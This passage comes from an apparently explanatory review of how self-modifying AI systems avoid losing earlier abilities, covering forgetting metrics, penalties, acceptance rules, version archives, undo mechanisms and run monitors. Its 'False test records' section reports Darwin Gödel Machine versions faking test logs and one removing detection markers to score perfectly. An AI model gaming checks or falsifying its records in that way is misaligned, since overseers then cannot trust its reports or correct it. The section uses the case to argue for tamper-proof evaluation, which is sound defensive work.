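where a_before and a_after are the accuracies before and after training. Subtracting F_chance from the observed share of losses, with a minimum of zero, gives the corrected figure.

If the 100 tests in the running example were four-option questions, F_chance would be (0.40/3) × 0.37, or about 5%, so guessing would account for roughly 5 of the 12 losses. The correction is easy to get wrong by hand. For a fall from 80% to 70% with no newly correct answers, the researchers write that it lowers forgetting from 10% to about 6%, but their formula gives 8%. The correction accounts only for guessing, not for other chance differences between runs.

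The study applied this measure to nearly 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, less than earlier research on sequential training would suggest, and was highest on questions about culture. Merging the weights of several models didn't reliably reduce it. Some knowledge that seemed lost was still in the model but didn't show up in the test results. For example, one model trained on code might answer a question about a US president and then add a block of code, making the answer hard to extract.

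Harmon and colleagues found that supervised training and reinforcement learning caused similar amounts of forgetting, which seems to contradict *RL's Razor*. But they compared published models whose developers had used different data and amounts of training, whereas in *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues gave both methods the same prompts. That controlled comparison is better evidence of how the training method affects forgetting, though Harmon and colleagues' results suggest that other choices can matter as much in practice.

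A system that keeps training also needs a measure that it can track over time. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) records each task's score as soon as the model finishes learning it and uses that as the reference:

F_k(t) = max(0, u_k(t) − u_k^post).

Here u_k(t) is the logarithm of perplexity on task k at step t, and u_k^post is its value right after the model learned the task. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a rise from 10 to 11 gives a forgetting value of log 1.1, or 0.095. The sum of F_k over the training steps reflects both how large each loss was and how long it lasted. A final test would miss a loss that the model had since recovered from, even if it had affected users for weeks.

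### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, in which a language model reads a passage, writes out some of its implications, and trains on that text. The model learns what to write through reinforcement learning. It produces several sets of training text, called self-edits, and the system trains a copy of the model on each one. The copies then answer questions about the passage without seeing it. A self-edit earns a reward of 1 if training on it improves the answers and 0 otherwise, although in the passage experiments only the best of the sampled self-edits earned the reward. SEAL raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's own training text worked better than text written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

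The reward doesn't measure accuracy on earlier passages, so a self-edit that teaches one passage and wipes out knowledge of ten others still earns the full reward. Accuracy on earlier passages did decline as self-edits accumulated. The model writes each self-edit with the passage in view and then trains on it without the passage, so the text can contain facts that the model would otherwise have considered very unlikely. *RL's Razor* may therefore not be grounds for considering this training safe, even though the model wrote the text.

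The system already trains and tests a copy for every self-edit, so a designer could add a regression penalty with little extra work. The reward could be the gain in accuracy on the new passage minus λ times the loss in accuracy on earlier ones, where accuracy is the fraction of questions answered correctly. *STABLE* (2025) instead leaves SEAL's way of writing self-edits unchanged and adds a gate that checks each update for forgetting, then rejects it or scales it down if needed. Scaling is possible because a weight update is a set of numbers, so it would not work the same way for a code edit.

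### Capability-Preserving Evolution

Yu and colleagues extend the idea from weights to the rest of a self-modifying system. Their method, Capability-Preserving Evolution, chooses the next version R_t by minimising

L_t(R) + λ Ω_t(R, R_(t−1)).

L_t is the loss on the new tasks, and Ω_t measures how far a version R departs from the parts of the previous version that supported old abilities. The penalty weight λ is measured in new-task loss per unit of Ω_t. With λ = 0, the system adapts to the new tasks without this penalty.

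The mathematical argument for this objective starts from a version that sits at a minimum of its loss on old tasks. Let g be the gradient of the new-task loss, the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, and let η be the step size. An unpenalised update moves the weights by −ηg. The old loss is flat to begin with at a minimum, so its rise depends on how sharply it curves:

rise in old loss ≈ (η²/2) gᵀHg.

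H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. In the two-weight example, H has the values 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving the important weight by one unit therefore adds 5 to the old loss, and moving the other by one unit adds 0.05, so the direction of a weight change can matter more than its size.

The formula also supports scaling updates down, as *STABLE* does. Halving a small update cuts the damage to a quarter but keeps about half of the gain on the new task. However, this argument depends on starting at a minimum of the old loss. Elsewhere, the slope of the loss matters more than its curvature when updates are small enough, so even a tiny update can raise or lower the loss. A language model is unlikely to be at an exact minimum for everything its users care about.

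Yu and colleagues built a separate version of the method for each part of the system:

| What changes | How the system protects old abilities |
|---|---|
| Workflow | The model that rewrites the workflow receives the original one's goals, output rules and ways of avoiding failures |
| Skills | The system checks new skills against records of old abilities, merges similar skills to make room, and avoids deleting skills with a good record |
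| Weights | Training adds an EWC penalty with λ = 10,000 |
| Memory | Entries become harder to rewrite or delete as evidence builds up that they help |

Only the version for weights calculates a penalty like the one in the formula. The version for workflows is closer to a detailed instruction, and the versions for skills and memory are sets of rules about what to keep. The curvature argument applies to these other versions only by analogy, since a workflow written as text has no derivatives. The memory version is also weaker because the model itself evaluates whether an entry helped, so it may protect a mistaken entry that it keeps accepting as correct.

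### The evidence that abilities erode

In the workflow experiment described earlier, the protected and unprotected systems started from the same workflow, built on simple tasks. With GPT-5.1, the protected system finished ahead on those simple tasks, by 52.8% to 41.8%, and also on the complex tasks that both had adapted to, by 33.4% to 23.9%. These averages give equal weight to three kinds of customer service, and the percentages imply the following counts:

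| Tasks | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, airline | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Simple, retail | 13 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Simple, telecom | 6 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Complex, airline | 9 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Complex, retail | 13 of 64 | 29 of 64 |
| Complex, telecom | 8 of 57 | 10 of 57 |

The 11-point gap on simple tasks is a difference of eight tasks out of 68, each attempted once. If the two workflows disagreed on 20 tasks, a split of 14 to 6 or better in favour of protection would occur by chance about 6% of the time. With GPT-5 nano, the gap was five simple tasks and four complex ones.

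Both scores were measured at the end of the run, so they don't show whether either system forgot anything. If the starting workflow solved 42% of simple tasks, the unprotected system lost nothing and the protected one improved. If it solved 60%, both got worse. A penalty that preserved old abilities at the expense of new ones should also have lowered the score on complex tasks, but that score rose by almost as much as the score on simple tasks. Protection may have helped mainly by keeping the workflow short and sensible, which is valuable but is not the same as preventing forgetting.

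The results for skills and weights raise a similar question. Each system learned three subjects in the order shown. The table shows how many percentage points higher the protected system's final accuracy was:

| Subject | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| **Skills** | GPT-5 nano | GPT-4o mini |
| Algebra | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| Geometry | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Number theory | +2.4 | +2.6 |
| **Weights** | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-3B |
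| Anatomy | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| Biochemistry | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Dentistry | +0.8 | +0.5 |

If protection worked only by preventing forgetting, it should help the oldest subject most. Protecting skills helped number theory most, although the system learned it last and had no later training that could make it forget. Merging similar skills may simply produce a better library. Protecting weights in Llama helped anatomy, the oldest subject, most, as expected if protection prevents forgetting. The smaller Qwen model probably had little to forget. Without protection, it finished at 29.4% on four-option anatomy questions, which by Harmon and colleagues' reasoning means it knew only about 6% of the answers and guessed the rest.

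The memory experiment does have a starting score, so it allows a before-and-after comparison. Two models each kept written notes on solving three kinds of mathematics problem, then updated them while working on geometry. Their average accuracy on the original three subjects was 83.9% before the geometry work, and fell to 81.6% without protection and 83.3% with it. But the unprotected loss was only about 28 answers out of 1,200, of which protection recovered 20. A repeat with different problems or a different random seed could easily change those numbers.

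The experiments are stronger evidence for protection together than individually. Each of the four kinds of change has results for two models, and the protected system had the higher average in all eight pairs. If protection had no effect, that would happen about once in 256 times. The evidence that unprotected systems lose much of their earlier capability is weaker, because the text gives both scores for only one loss, the 2.3 points for memory.

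### When the penalty protects the wrong things

The mathematical guarantee for Capability-Preserving Evolution depends on an assumption that the penalty is large wherever the old loss is sensitive. For small updates, Yu and colleagues write the penalty as ½ΔᵀMΔ, where Δ is the update and M is a matrix that sets the cost of each direction. They assume that there is a constant c such that, for every update,

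ΔᵀHΔ ≤ c × ΔᵀMΔ.

The rise in old loss is then at most about

(c/2λ²) gᵀM⁻¹g.

When λ is already large, doubling it cuts this limit to a quarter and the new-task gain to about half.

The assumption holds for some c whenever M penalizes movement in every direction, even if the penalty uses no information about old tasks, so the important question is how large c has to be. In the two-weight example, c is 1 when the penalty uses the right importances, 10 when it gives both weights an importance of 1, and 100 when it swaps the right importances. With the swapped importances and λ = 0.1, training moves the important weight by 1.96 and raises the old loss to 19.2, almost four times the damage of training with no penalty.

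Real importance estimates can also be wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network that played one Atari game. Noise that mostly avoided the important weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were informative. But noise confined to directions that the estimates rated as having no effect did as much harm as noise that mostly avoided the important weights, so the estimates rated some harmful changes as harmless. For their weight experiments, Yu and colleagues estimated importance from 100 examples per stage, a sample that could easily contain no example of a rare skill.

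*RL's Razor* gives further evidence against relying on weight movement. In its toy experiment, the distance the weights moved, adjusted for their importance to the old task, explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for the KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues saw large weight changes with no forgetting and small ones with a good deal of forgetting. Large changes can be harmless because swapping two units inside a network, along with all their connections, can change many weights substantially without changing any output, though EWC would penalise the swap heavily.

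An output penalty can also be small when an update breaks a right answer and large when an update improves one. Suppose the old model gives the right answer a probability of 51% and the only other answer 49%, and the system always uses the likelier one. If an update reverses the two numbers, the system now gets the question wrong, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If another update raises the probability of a right answer from 60% to 99%, the divergence is 1.18, over a thousand times as much. Focal distillation also penalises such improvements, because it penalises any change in the scores for a right answer.

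Workflows have no formal measure of distance, but the size of a change to them also doesn't reliably predict its effect on behaviour. Xu's system wrote a harness in which one rule made a whole category of tasks impossible, and a complete rewrite of a program can leave its behaviour unchanged.

A designer can test a penalty before relying on it. The system trains several candidates from the same version, with different values of λ and different training data, and runs each one on the protected set. If candidates with larger penalties Ω also have higher regression rates, the penalty predicts regressions, and the designer can adjust λ. If the two are unrelated, raising λ will mostly slow learning, and the designer needs a different penalty or better estimates of importance.

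## Applying the penalty over many modifications

A self-modifying system may change itself a hundred times, and a rule that judges each change correctly can still give a poor result over the whole run. It may allow small losses that add up, stop accepting changes while improvement is still possible, or accept a good change that leads to no further improvement. Cai and colleagues have derived what one acceptance rule guarantees over a whole run, and the point at which it can no longer accept any change.

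### Failed and retained tasks

The theory covers systems that change only their harness. Each attempt at a task earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a candidate is better if it has a higher average reward over all the tasks users bring. A separate check marks each attempt as a failure or not. The current version's failure rate, Z, is the share of its attempts marked as failures.

Because agents behave somewhat randomly, the theory divides tasks into failed and retained by weight. A task that the current version fails three times in ten counts 30% as failed and 70% as retained. Replacing the current version with the candidate then changes the average reward by

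L + (1 − Z) × (average change on retained tasks).

L is the failure rate multiplied by the average change on failed tasks, so it measures how much those tasks add to the overall result. Let D be the average size of the change on retained tasks, counting rises and falls alike. The average change on retained tasks can't be lower than −D, so if D is at most δ,

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ.

In the running example of 100 tests, the current version passes 60, and the candidate gains 15 and loses 12. If these results are perfectly repeatable, Z is 0.40, L is 15/100 = 0.15 and D is 12/60 = 0.20. The bound is 0.15 − 0.6 × 0.20 = +0.03, which is exactly the improvement in the average. With less repeatable results, the bound is usually lower than the real improvement because D also includes improvements on retained tasks.

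With N repeatable pass-or-fail tests, L = w/N and (1 − Z)D = ℓ/N, so the bound with the measured D is (w − ℓ)/N. This is a regression penalty with λ = 1, and the limit δ caps the regression rate ρ.

### The two-gate rule

A designer can only estimate L, D and Z from a validation set. Cai and colleagues' two-gate rule accepts a candidate if the estimate of L is at least a threshold τ and the estimate of D is at most δ. The designer must also choose thresholds that leave a positive margin after allowing for measurement error:

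Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0.

Here Z is the measured failure rate, and the three ε terms are the possible errors in L, Z and D. The margin Δ is the guaranteed gain, meaning that the probability that the rule adopts a candidate with a true gain below Δ is at most a limit the designer sets in advance.

If there is no measurement error and the rule allows a change of δ = 0.20 on retained tasks, τ must exceed 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. With τ = 0.15, the candidate in the example passes with a guaranteed gain of 0.03.

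The guarantee limits the total change across the retained tasks, but it doesn't protect each ability. If ten of the 12 losses fall in one skill, as in the earlier example, D is still 0.20. For a group that makes up a share s of the retained tasks, the rule only guarantees that the average change within the group is at most δ/s. For ten tests out of 60, that limit is 0.20 × 6 = 1.2, which has no effect because a reward can't change by more than 1.

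The paper gives a stricter condition for designers who need to protect groups of tasks. The average change over the worst-affected share α of retained tasks must be at most δ, which protects every group at least that large. With α = 1/6, the worst-affected share is ten of the 60 tests, so δ = 0.20 allows two losses and the candidate with 12 fails. In the worst case, estimating this average takes about 1/α times as many tasks, or six times as many here.

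### How the guaranteed gains add up

After many attempts, the final version's average reward exceeds the original's by at least the sum of Δ over all accepted changes, with probability at least 1 − β, where β is the sum of the attempts' error risks. If none of these errors occurs, each accepted change gains at least Δ, and the gains add up because each version starts from the one before. The attempts don't have to be independent, so the bound still applies when each version writes the next change.

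Suppose the system in the example keeps finding changes that gain 15 tests and lose 12, and the designer keeps τ = 0.15 and δ = 0.20:

| Change | Tests passed before | Guaranteed gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.030 | Accept |
| 2 | 63 | 0.024 | Accept |
| 3 | 66 | 0.018 | Accept |
| 4 | 69 | 0.012 | Accept |
| 5 | 72 | 0.006 | Accept |
| 6 | 75 | 0 | Reject |

The five accepted changes raise the score by 0.15, of which the theorem guarantees 0.09. The sixth change is as good as the others, but the system now has more to lose, and the allowed loss has grown to equal τ.

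The rising score can hide severe losses. Suppose each of the first three changes breaks 12 tests that the original version passed. Their 45 wins can include all 40 tests that the original failed, plus five that an earlier change had broken. The system then passes 69 tests, and the original passed all 31 that it fails. Cai and colleagues also give an upper limit on the total change in task rewards along the way, but for these three changes it comes to 1.82. The average difference between the first and last versions can't exceed 1 anyway, so the limit doesn't rule out any outcome here.

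A penalty weight λ above 1 limits total losses over any number of changes. If every accepted change satisfies w > λℓ on the same repeatable tests, its net gain w − ℓ is greater than (λ − 1)ℓ. The net gains together can't exceed the number of tests the original version failed, which is 40 in the example. Total losses are therefore less than 40/(λ − 1), which is 40 with λ = 2, 20 with λ = 3 and 10 with λ = 5. With λ = 1 the formula gives no limit. This is a good reason to choose a larger λ for a long run than for a single change, though chance errors in w and ℓ weaken the result.

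### What the guarantee assumes

The reward must stay the same throughout the run, and users must bring the same mix of tasks whichever version they are using. The designer has to judge candidates on tasks the system did not use when it wrote the change. After adopting each change, the designer also has to collect new reference tasks, because the old ones record the previous version's failures and were already used to select its successor.

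If the mix of tasks shifts, the guaranteed total gain falls by the sum of the shifts, including those at steps where the system rejected the modification. The size of a shift is roughly the share of requests that move from one kind of task to another. In the example, a 2% shift at each of the five steps would subtract 0.10, more than the guaranteed gain of 0.09.

The guarantee is also weaker if the reward differs from what people want. If the two never differ by more than 0.01 on any outcome, the designer must subtract 0.02 from the guarantee, but only once for the whole run. For an ability that the reward ignores, the difference could be as large as 1.

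The largest practical obstacle is measurement error. Cai and colleagues illustrate the theory with 1,000 failed tasks, 2,000 reference tasks and 20,000 runs of each version on every task evaluated. Their formulas still give a total error of about 0.10 for the retained tasks. With δ = 0.05, the rule could not approve any modification once the measured failure rate fell to about 22%, and a single comparison near that point would take roughly 100 million runs. These formulas are deliberately cautious, and the paper's appendix gives tighter ones for paired runs and for tasks with little variation. Even so, a designer is unlikely to be able to do enough runs to get the full guarantee for a language-model agent.

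### Why the rule eventually stops

Even with accurate measurements, the two-gate rule has a ceiling. The gain from failed tasks must exceed the largest loss that the rule allows on retained tasks, but it can't exceed the failure rate. If a system fails 5% of its tests, fixing all of them adds only 0.05. With repeatable pass-or-fail results, the rule can approve a change only if

Z > (1 − Z)δ + ε,

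where ε is the total error for the retained tasks. Moving the terms with Z to one side gives

Z > (δ + ε)/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, this is 0.08/1.05, so the rule approves nothing once the failure rate is below about 7.6%. Other settings give these minimum failure rates:

| Allowed change δ | No measurement error | Total error of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 7.6% |
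| 0.20 | 16.7% | 19.2% |

The rule stops sooner if the current version sometimes succeeds on the tasks counted as failed, because those tasks then leave less room for improvement. If its average reward on them is already 0.3, the denominator becomes 0.7 + δ, and the 7.6% rises to 10.7%.

A designer can lower δ as the system improves, but measurement noise limits how far. Suppose the system solves each task half the time, and the designer runs the system and an exact copy three times each on every task. Their success rates on each task will differ by 0.31 on average, so a strict limit on D would reject the copy.

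### Measuring the candidate's own losses

The ceiling comes from treating the whole allowed change as a loss, even when the candidate has lost almost nothing. Cai and colleagues' alternative, the measured-margin rule, uses the loss it observes. Let D⁻ be the average fall on retained tasks, with rises counted as zero. The rule accepts a candidate if D⁻ is within a set limit and

L − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(D⁻ + ε_D⁻) > 0,

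with measured values for L, Z and D⁻.

Suppose a system fails 4% of its tests, and a candidate fixes half of those and breaks nothing. Under the two-gate rule with δ = 0.05, the gain from failed tasks must exceed 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048, so the candidate's gain of 0.02 is too small even without measurement error. The measured-margin rule accepts the candidate if the error terms add up to less than 0.02. With matching settings, it also accepts every candidate that the two-gate rule accepts and has the same limit on the risk of a harmful adoption, so it is the better choice in most cases.

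Smaller improvements inevitably take more runs to check. Let u be the gap between the current average reward and the maximum of 1. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any procedure that reliably distinguishes a gain of u/2 from an equal loss needs at least Z/(10u) expected runs of the candidate. With Z = 10% and u = 1%, that is only one run, so the bound shows how the number of runs grows but is too low to estimate how many are needed. In their design, the number of runs per task, the number of failed tasks and the number of reference tasks each grow roughly in proportion to 1/u². The total number of runs therefore grows with 1/u⁴, so halving the gap takes about 16 times as many runs.

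### Too few good candidates, or too little evidence

When a system stops accepting changes, its designer needs to know whether it has run out of good candidates or is rejecting them. The designer can't tell from the record of decisions, because a rejected candidate may have been harmful or merely unproven.

Cai and colleagues test a sample of all candidate changes, including rejected ones, on tasks the system did not use to write or judge changes. They then estimate a range for the share that meet a chosen standard. If the top of the range is low, the system rarely writes good changes and needs a better way of proposing them. If the bottom is fairly high and the tests confirm that the rule rejected some good candidates, the system needs more validation data. If the range is wide, the cause remains unknown.

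This was tested on DS-1000, a set of data science programming problems, using three ways of generating changes and 96 outputs from each, or 288 in total. To meet the standard, an output needed an L of at least 0.05 and a D of at most 0.50. The original validation, which used 48 tasks in each of four settings, approved only two outputs, but about a third met the standard in the additional tests.

This suggests a shortage of evidence, but the standard was too loose to settle the question. With δ = 0.50, an L of 0.05 guarantees an overall gain only if the current version fails more than 90% of its tasks. The estimates also came from three runs per task and had wide ranges, such as 13.5% to 64.6% for one method. The stronger evidence is a single rejected candidate that the researchers confirmed with new runs. Those runs put its overall gain on those tasks at 0.056 or more. In the original validation,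 its estimated L was 0.146, but the lower end of the range was 0.038, just short of the required 0.05.

Tests of current performance also can't show whether a change will help or hinder later ones. Cai and colleagues construct two systems that start with identical versions, make the same successful first change and give the same results in every first-round test. One can improve again in the next round, but the other never does. A designer who kept only the latest version of the second system would have no other version to build on.

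### Keeping old versions to build on

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-rewriting coding agent, keeps an archive of its versions as a tree. At each step it picks one version, has it edit itself, and tests the resulting child on several tasks. It favours higher-scoring versions as parents, but a lower-scoring one can still start a new branch. If one line of changes stops improving, the search can return to an older version and branch from there.

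Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that a version's own score is a poor guide to which branch to extend. A version can solve many programming tasks and be bad at improving itself, or the reverse. Their system judges each version by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants:

clade score = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade.

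For example, suppose version A passes 30 of 50 tests and its descendants pass 22 of 50, while version B passes 25 of 50 and its descendants pass 37 of 50. A's own score is higher than B's, 60% against 50%. But B's clade score is 62% and A's is 52%, so the search will usually extend B.

The system picks the next parent by Thompson sampling. For each version, it draws a random number from a range of plausible clade scores, which is wider when the clade has few test results, and it extends the version with the highest draw. It therefore extends strong branches most often, but still occasionally extends a branch with little evidence. It decides separately whether to create another version or run one more test on an existing one, so a new version that fails its first few tests doesn't use up the testing budget. At the end, it selects the version with the highest pessimistic estimate of its success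 rate, which gives some protection against a lucky score.

In Wang, Piękos and colleagues' experiments, clade scores had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 with long-term improvement on two programming benchmarks. The scores that guide two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent from the clade-based search solved 56.67% of tasks, compared with 53.33% and 50% for the other two systems. All three percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, so the test set was probably small and the lead may be only one or two tasks. The correlations are better evidence for using clade scores than the final benchmark results.

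Neither search counts the abilities a new version loses relative to its parent, and a clade score can hide these losses because it is an average. An archive doesn't detect the losses either, but it makes the abilities easier to recover because it keeps the version that had them.

The mathematical argument for clade scores also assumes that only the final version's performance counts. That assumption suits a search in a test environment, but not a system that serves customers throughout, because they would have to use the worse versions that come before the better one. The designer can separate search from deployment by letting the search build on any version in the archive and applying the regression penalty only when choosing which version people will use. TRIAGE does something similar on a small scale, letting the next round start from a weaker version but delivering the best one.

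### False test records

Searching for high scores over many generations also favours versions that make their results look better than they are. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers reported that some versions wrote logs of tests they had never run. When the developers asked the system to reduce this behaviour, one version scored perfectly by removing the markers the detection code used.

A regression penalty doesn't help when test records are false, because an ability that is broken but recorded as passing counts as no loss. Keeping an archive can make the problem worse. A version that falsifies its results gets a high score, so the search builds on it, and its descendants inherit the code that produces the false records. With clade scores, the descendants' false results also raise the ancestor's score.

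The program that runs the tests and compares the results therefore has to be outside the part of the system that can change. It should start the tests itself and read the outcomes from them, not from the agent's report. The system may need to read past results to find its weaknesses, but it should not be able to edit them. It should also not be able to edit any logging code that the checks depend on, since the version that removed the markers did not have to alter any scores.

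### Undoing a change that later proves harmful

The system accepts or rejects each change using the evidence available at the time, but some harm appears only later. The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber and colleagues developed in the 1990s, later undoes accepted changes that have not been followed by lasting improvement. Before each change, the system saves the parts it will modify. At intervals, it calculates the average reward per unit of time since the start and since each surviving change. These averages must rise from the earliest starting point to the latest. If they don't, the system undoes the most recent change and checks again.

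Suppose a system earns 50 points in its first 100 steps and then makes change A. It earns 70 points in the next 100 steps, makes change B, and earns 65 in the 100 after that. Its average reward per step is 185/300 = 0.62 since the start, 135/200 = 0.68 since A, and 65/100 = 0.65 since B. The average since B is lower than the average since A, so the system undoes B. It keeps A, because 0.68 is higher than 0.62.

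These averages include the time the system spends learning and testing, so a change that wastes effort counts as harmful even if the final scores are good. But because the algorithm uses total reward, it can miss the loss of a single ability. It may also undo a harmless change if the tasks happen to get harder soon afterwards.

Undoing a change requires enough information to restore the earlier state. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied how often agents that edit their own harness have this information. If an agent sets a time limit to 60 seconds, you can't tell from the new setting whether the old limit was 30 seconds or there was none, so the system has to record the old value before making the change. Some changes also depend on order. If an agent adds a filter at the front of a chain of programs that process each request, undoing the change means restoring the whole chain's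 earlier order.

Each change in the study came with one program to record the old state and another to restore it. The researchers ran these programs from many starting states, because a restore program that works from one may fail from another. A change passed if the restored state matched the original closely enough in at least 19 of 20 hidden cases similar to those used in development, and in at least 19 of 20 hidden cases with a different structure.

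The language model gpt-oss-120b proposed one change for each of 600 tasks. Of the 600 changes, 478 improved the harness, but 197 of those (41%) failed the recovery check. An acceptance rule based only on task scores would have adopted all 197.

Most of these failures occurred because the model had too few kinds of undo operation. A separate program with access to the full earlier state could repair only 48 of the 197 using the basic operations for settings, prompts, tools and routing. With additional operations for files, network connections and ordered chains, it could repair 191. The model itself repaired 180 of them in up to four attempts, leaving the original improvements unchanged. More detailed feedback helped when the model had only the basic operations, but reduced the number of repairs with the larger set from 180 to 167. That drop did not recur with a different model and setup.

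The method was less successful on 300 new tasks. Stricter checking, with 20 development states instead of 2, reduced the share of accepted undo programs that were faulty from 16.8% to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks with an acceptable undo program from 49.7% to 35.0%.

Restoring saved copies is simpler than EvoUndo and did better where it was possible. The researchers saved copies of the affected parts before each change, then tried to undo that change without losing later ones. When the later changes affected other parts of the harness, the saved copies worked in all 300 cases and EvoUndo in 243. When they affected the same part, the saved copies worked in 159 cases and EvoUndo in 131. EvoUndo never succeeded where the saved copy failed. Sah and colleagues intend EvoUndo for situations where exact copies are unavailable or insufficient, but they haven't shown that it works better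 there.

For prompts, code and files, designers should therefore save a complete copy of every accepted version. The system can then always return to an earlier version, but removing a single old change may still be hard. If designers discover after change 100 that change 12 was harmful, returning to version 11 also discards the 88 later changes, many of them probably useful. The alternative is to write a new change that repairs the damage and test it like any other candidate. Neither method can recall an email or a payment, and EvoUndo doesn't model effects on outside services.

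### Watching the whole run

A designer can also monitor the run for signs that new changes are undoing earlier progress, and stop it before the losses get large. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines three measurements after each improvement cycle. It estimates the risk of regression from the stability of past results, checks fixed constraints such as valid program syntax, and calculates how far the output has drifted in meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern.

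The run stops if the regression risk or the drift passes a limit set from trial data, or if a cycle satisfies none of the constraints. It also stops when quality has changed by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row, or after a maximum number of cycles (20 in the main experiments). Stopping when quality levels off saves effort and avoids unnecessary risk, because each further cycle can still break something even when there is little left to gain.

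The researchers tested the monitor with Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness. Each series of cycles covered one task. Average quality rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, but by only 3.8% in truthfulness, where all 170 constraint violations occurred. In more than half of these, the model fabricated information.

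The regression results are harder to interpret. Sahoo and colleagues report 170 regressions in 3,780 cycles, 117 of them in a single task whose score kept swinging up and down. But each task ran for at most 20 cycles, so the 117 must be either a mistake or a count of something other than cycles with a regression. The paper also states that 27.5% of tasks converged and, elsewhere, that 91.5% did, but both times it gives the count as 173 out of 189, which matches the higher figure.

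These inconsistencies make the experiment weak evidence that the monitor prevents regressions. The experiment also works on one task at a time, so it doesn't measure losses on other tasks. Sahoo and colleagues suggest stopping after five to seven cycles, because most of the gains came early and later gains came with more drift. A system that changes itself across many kinds of task may need a very different limit. Its designer would have to find that limit by tracking gains and losses on the protected set.
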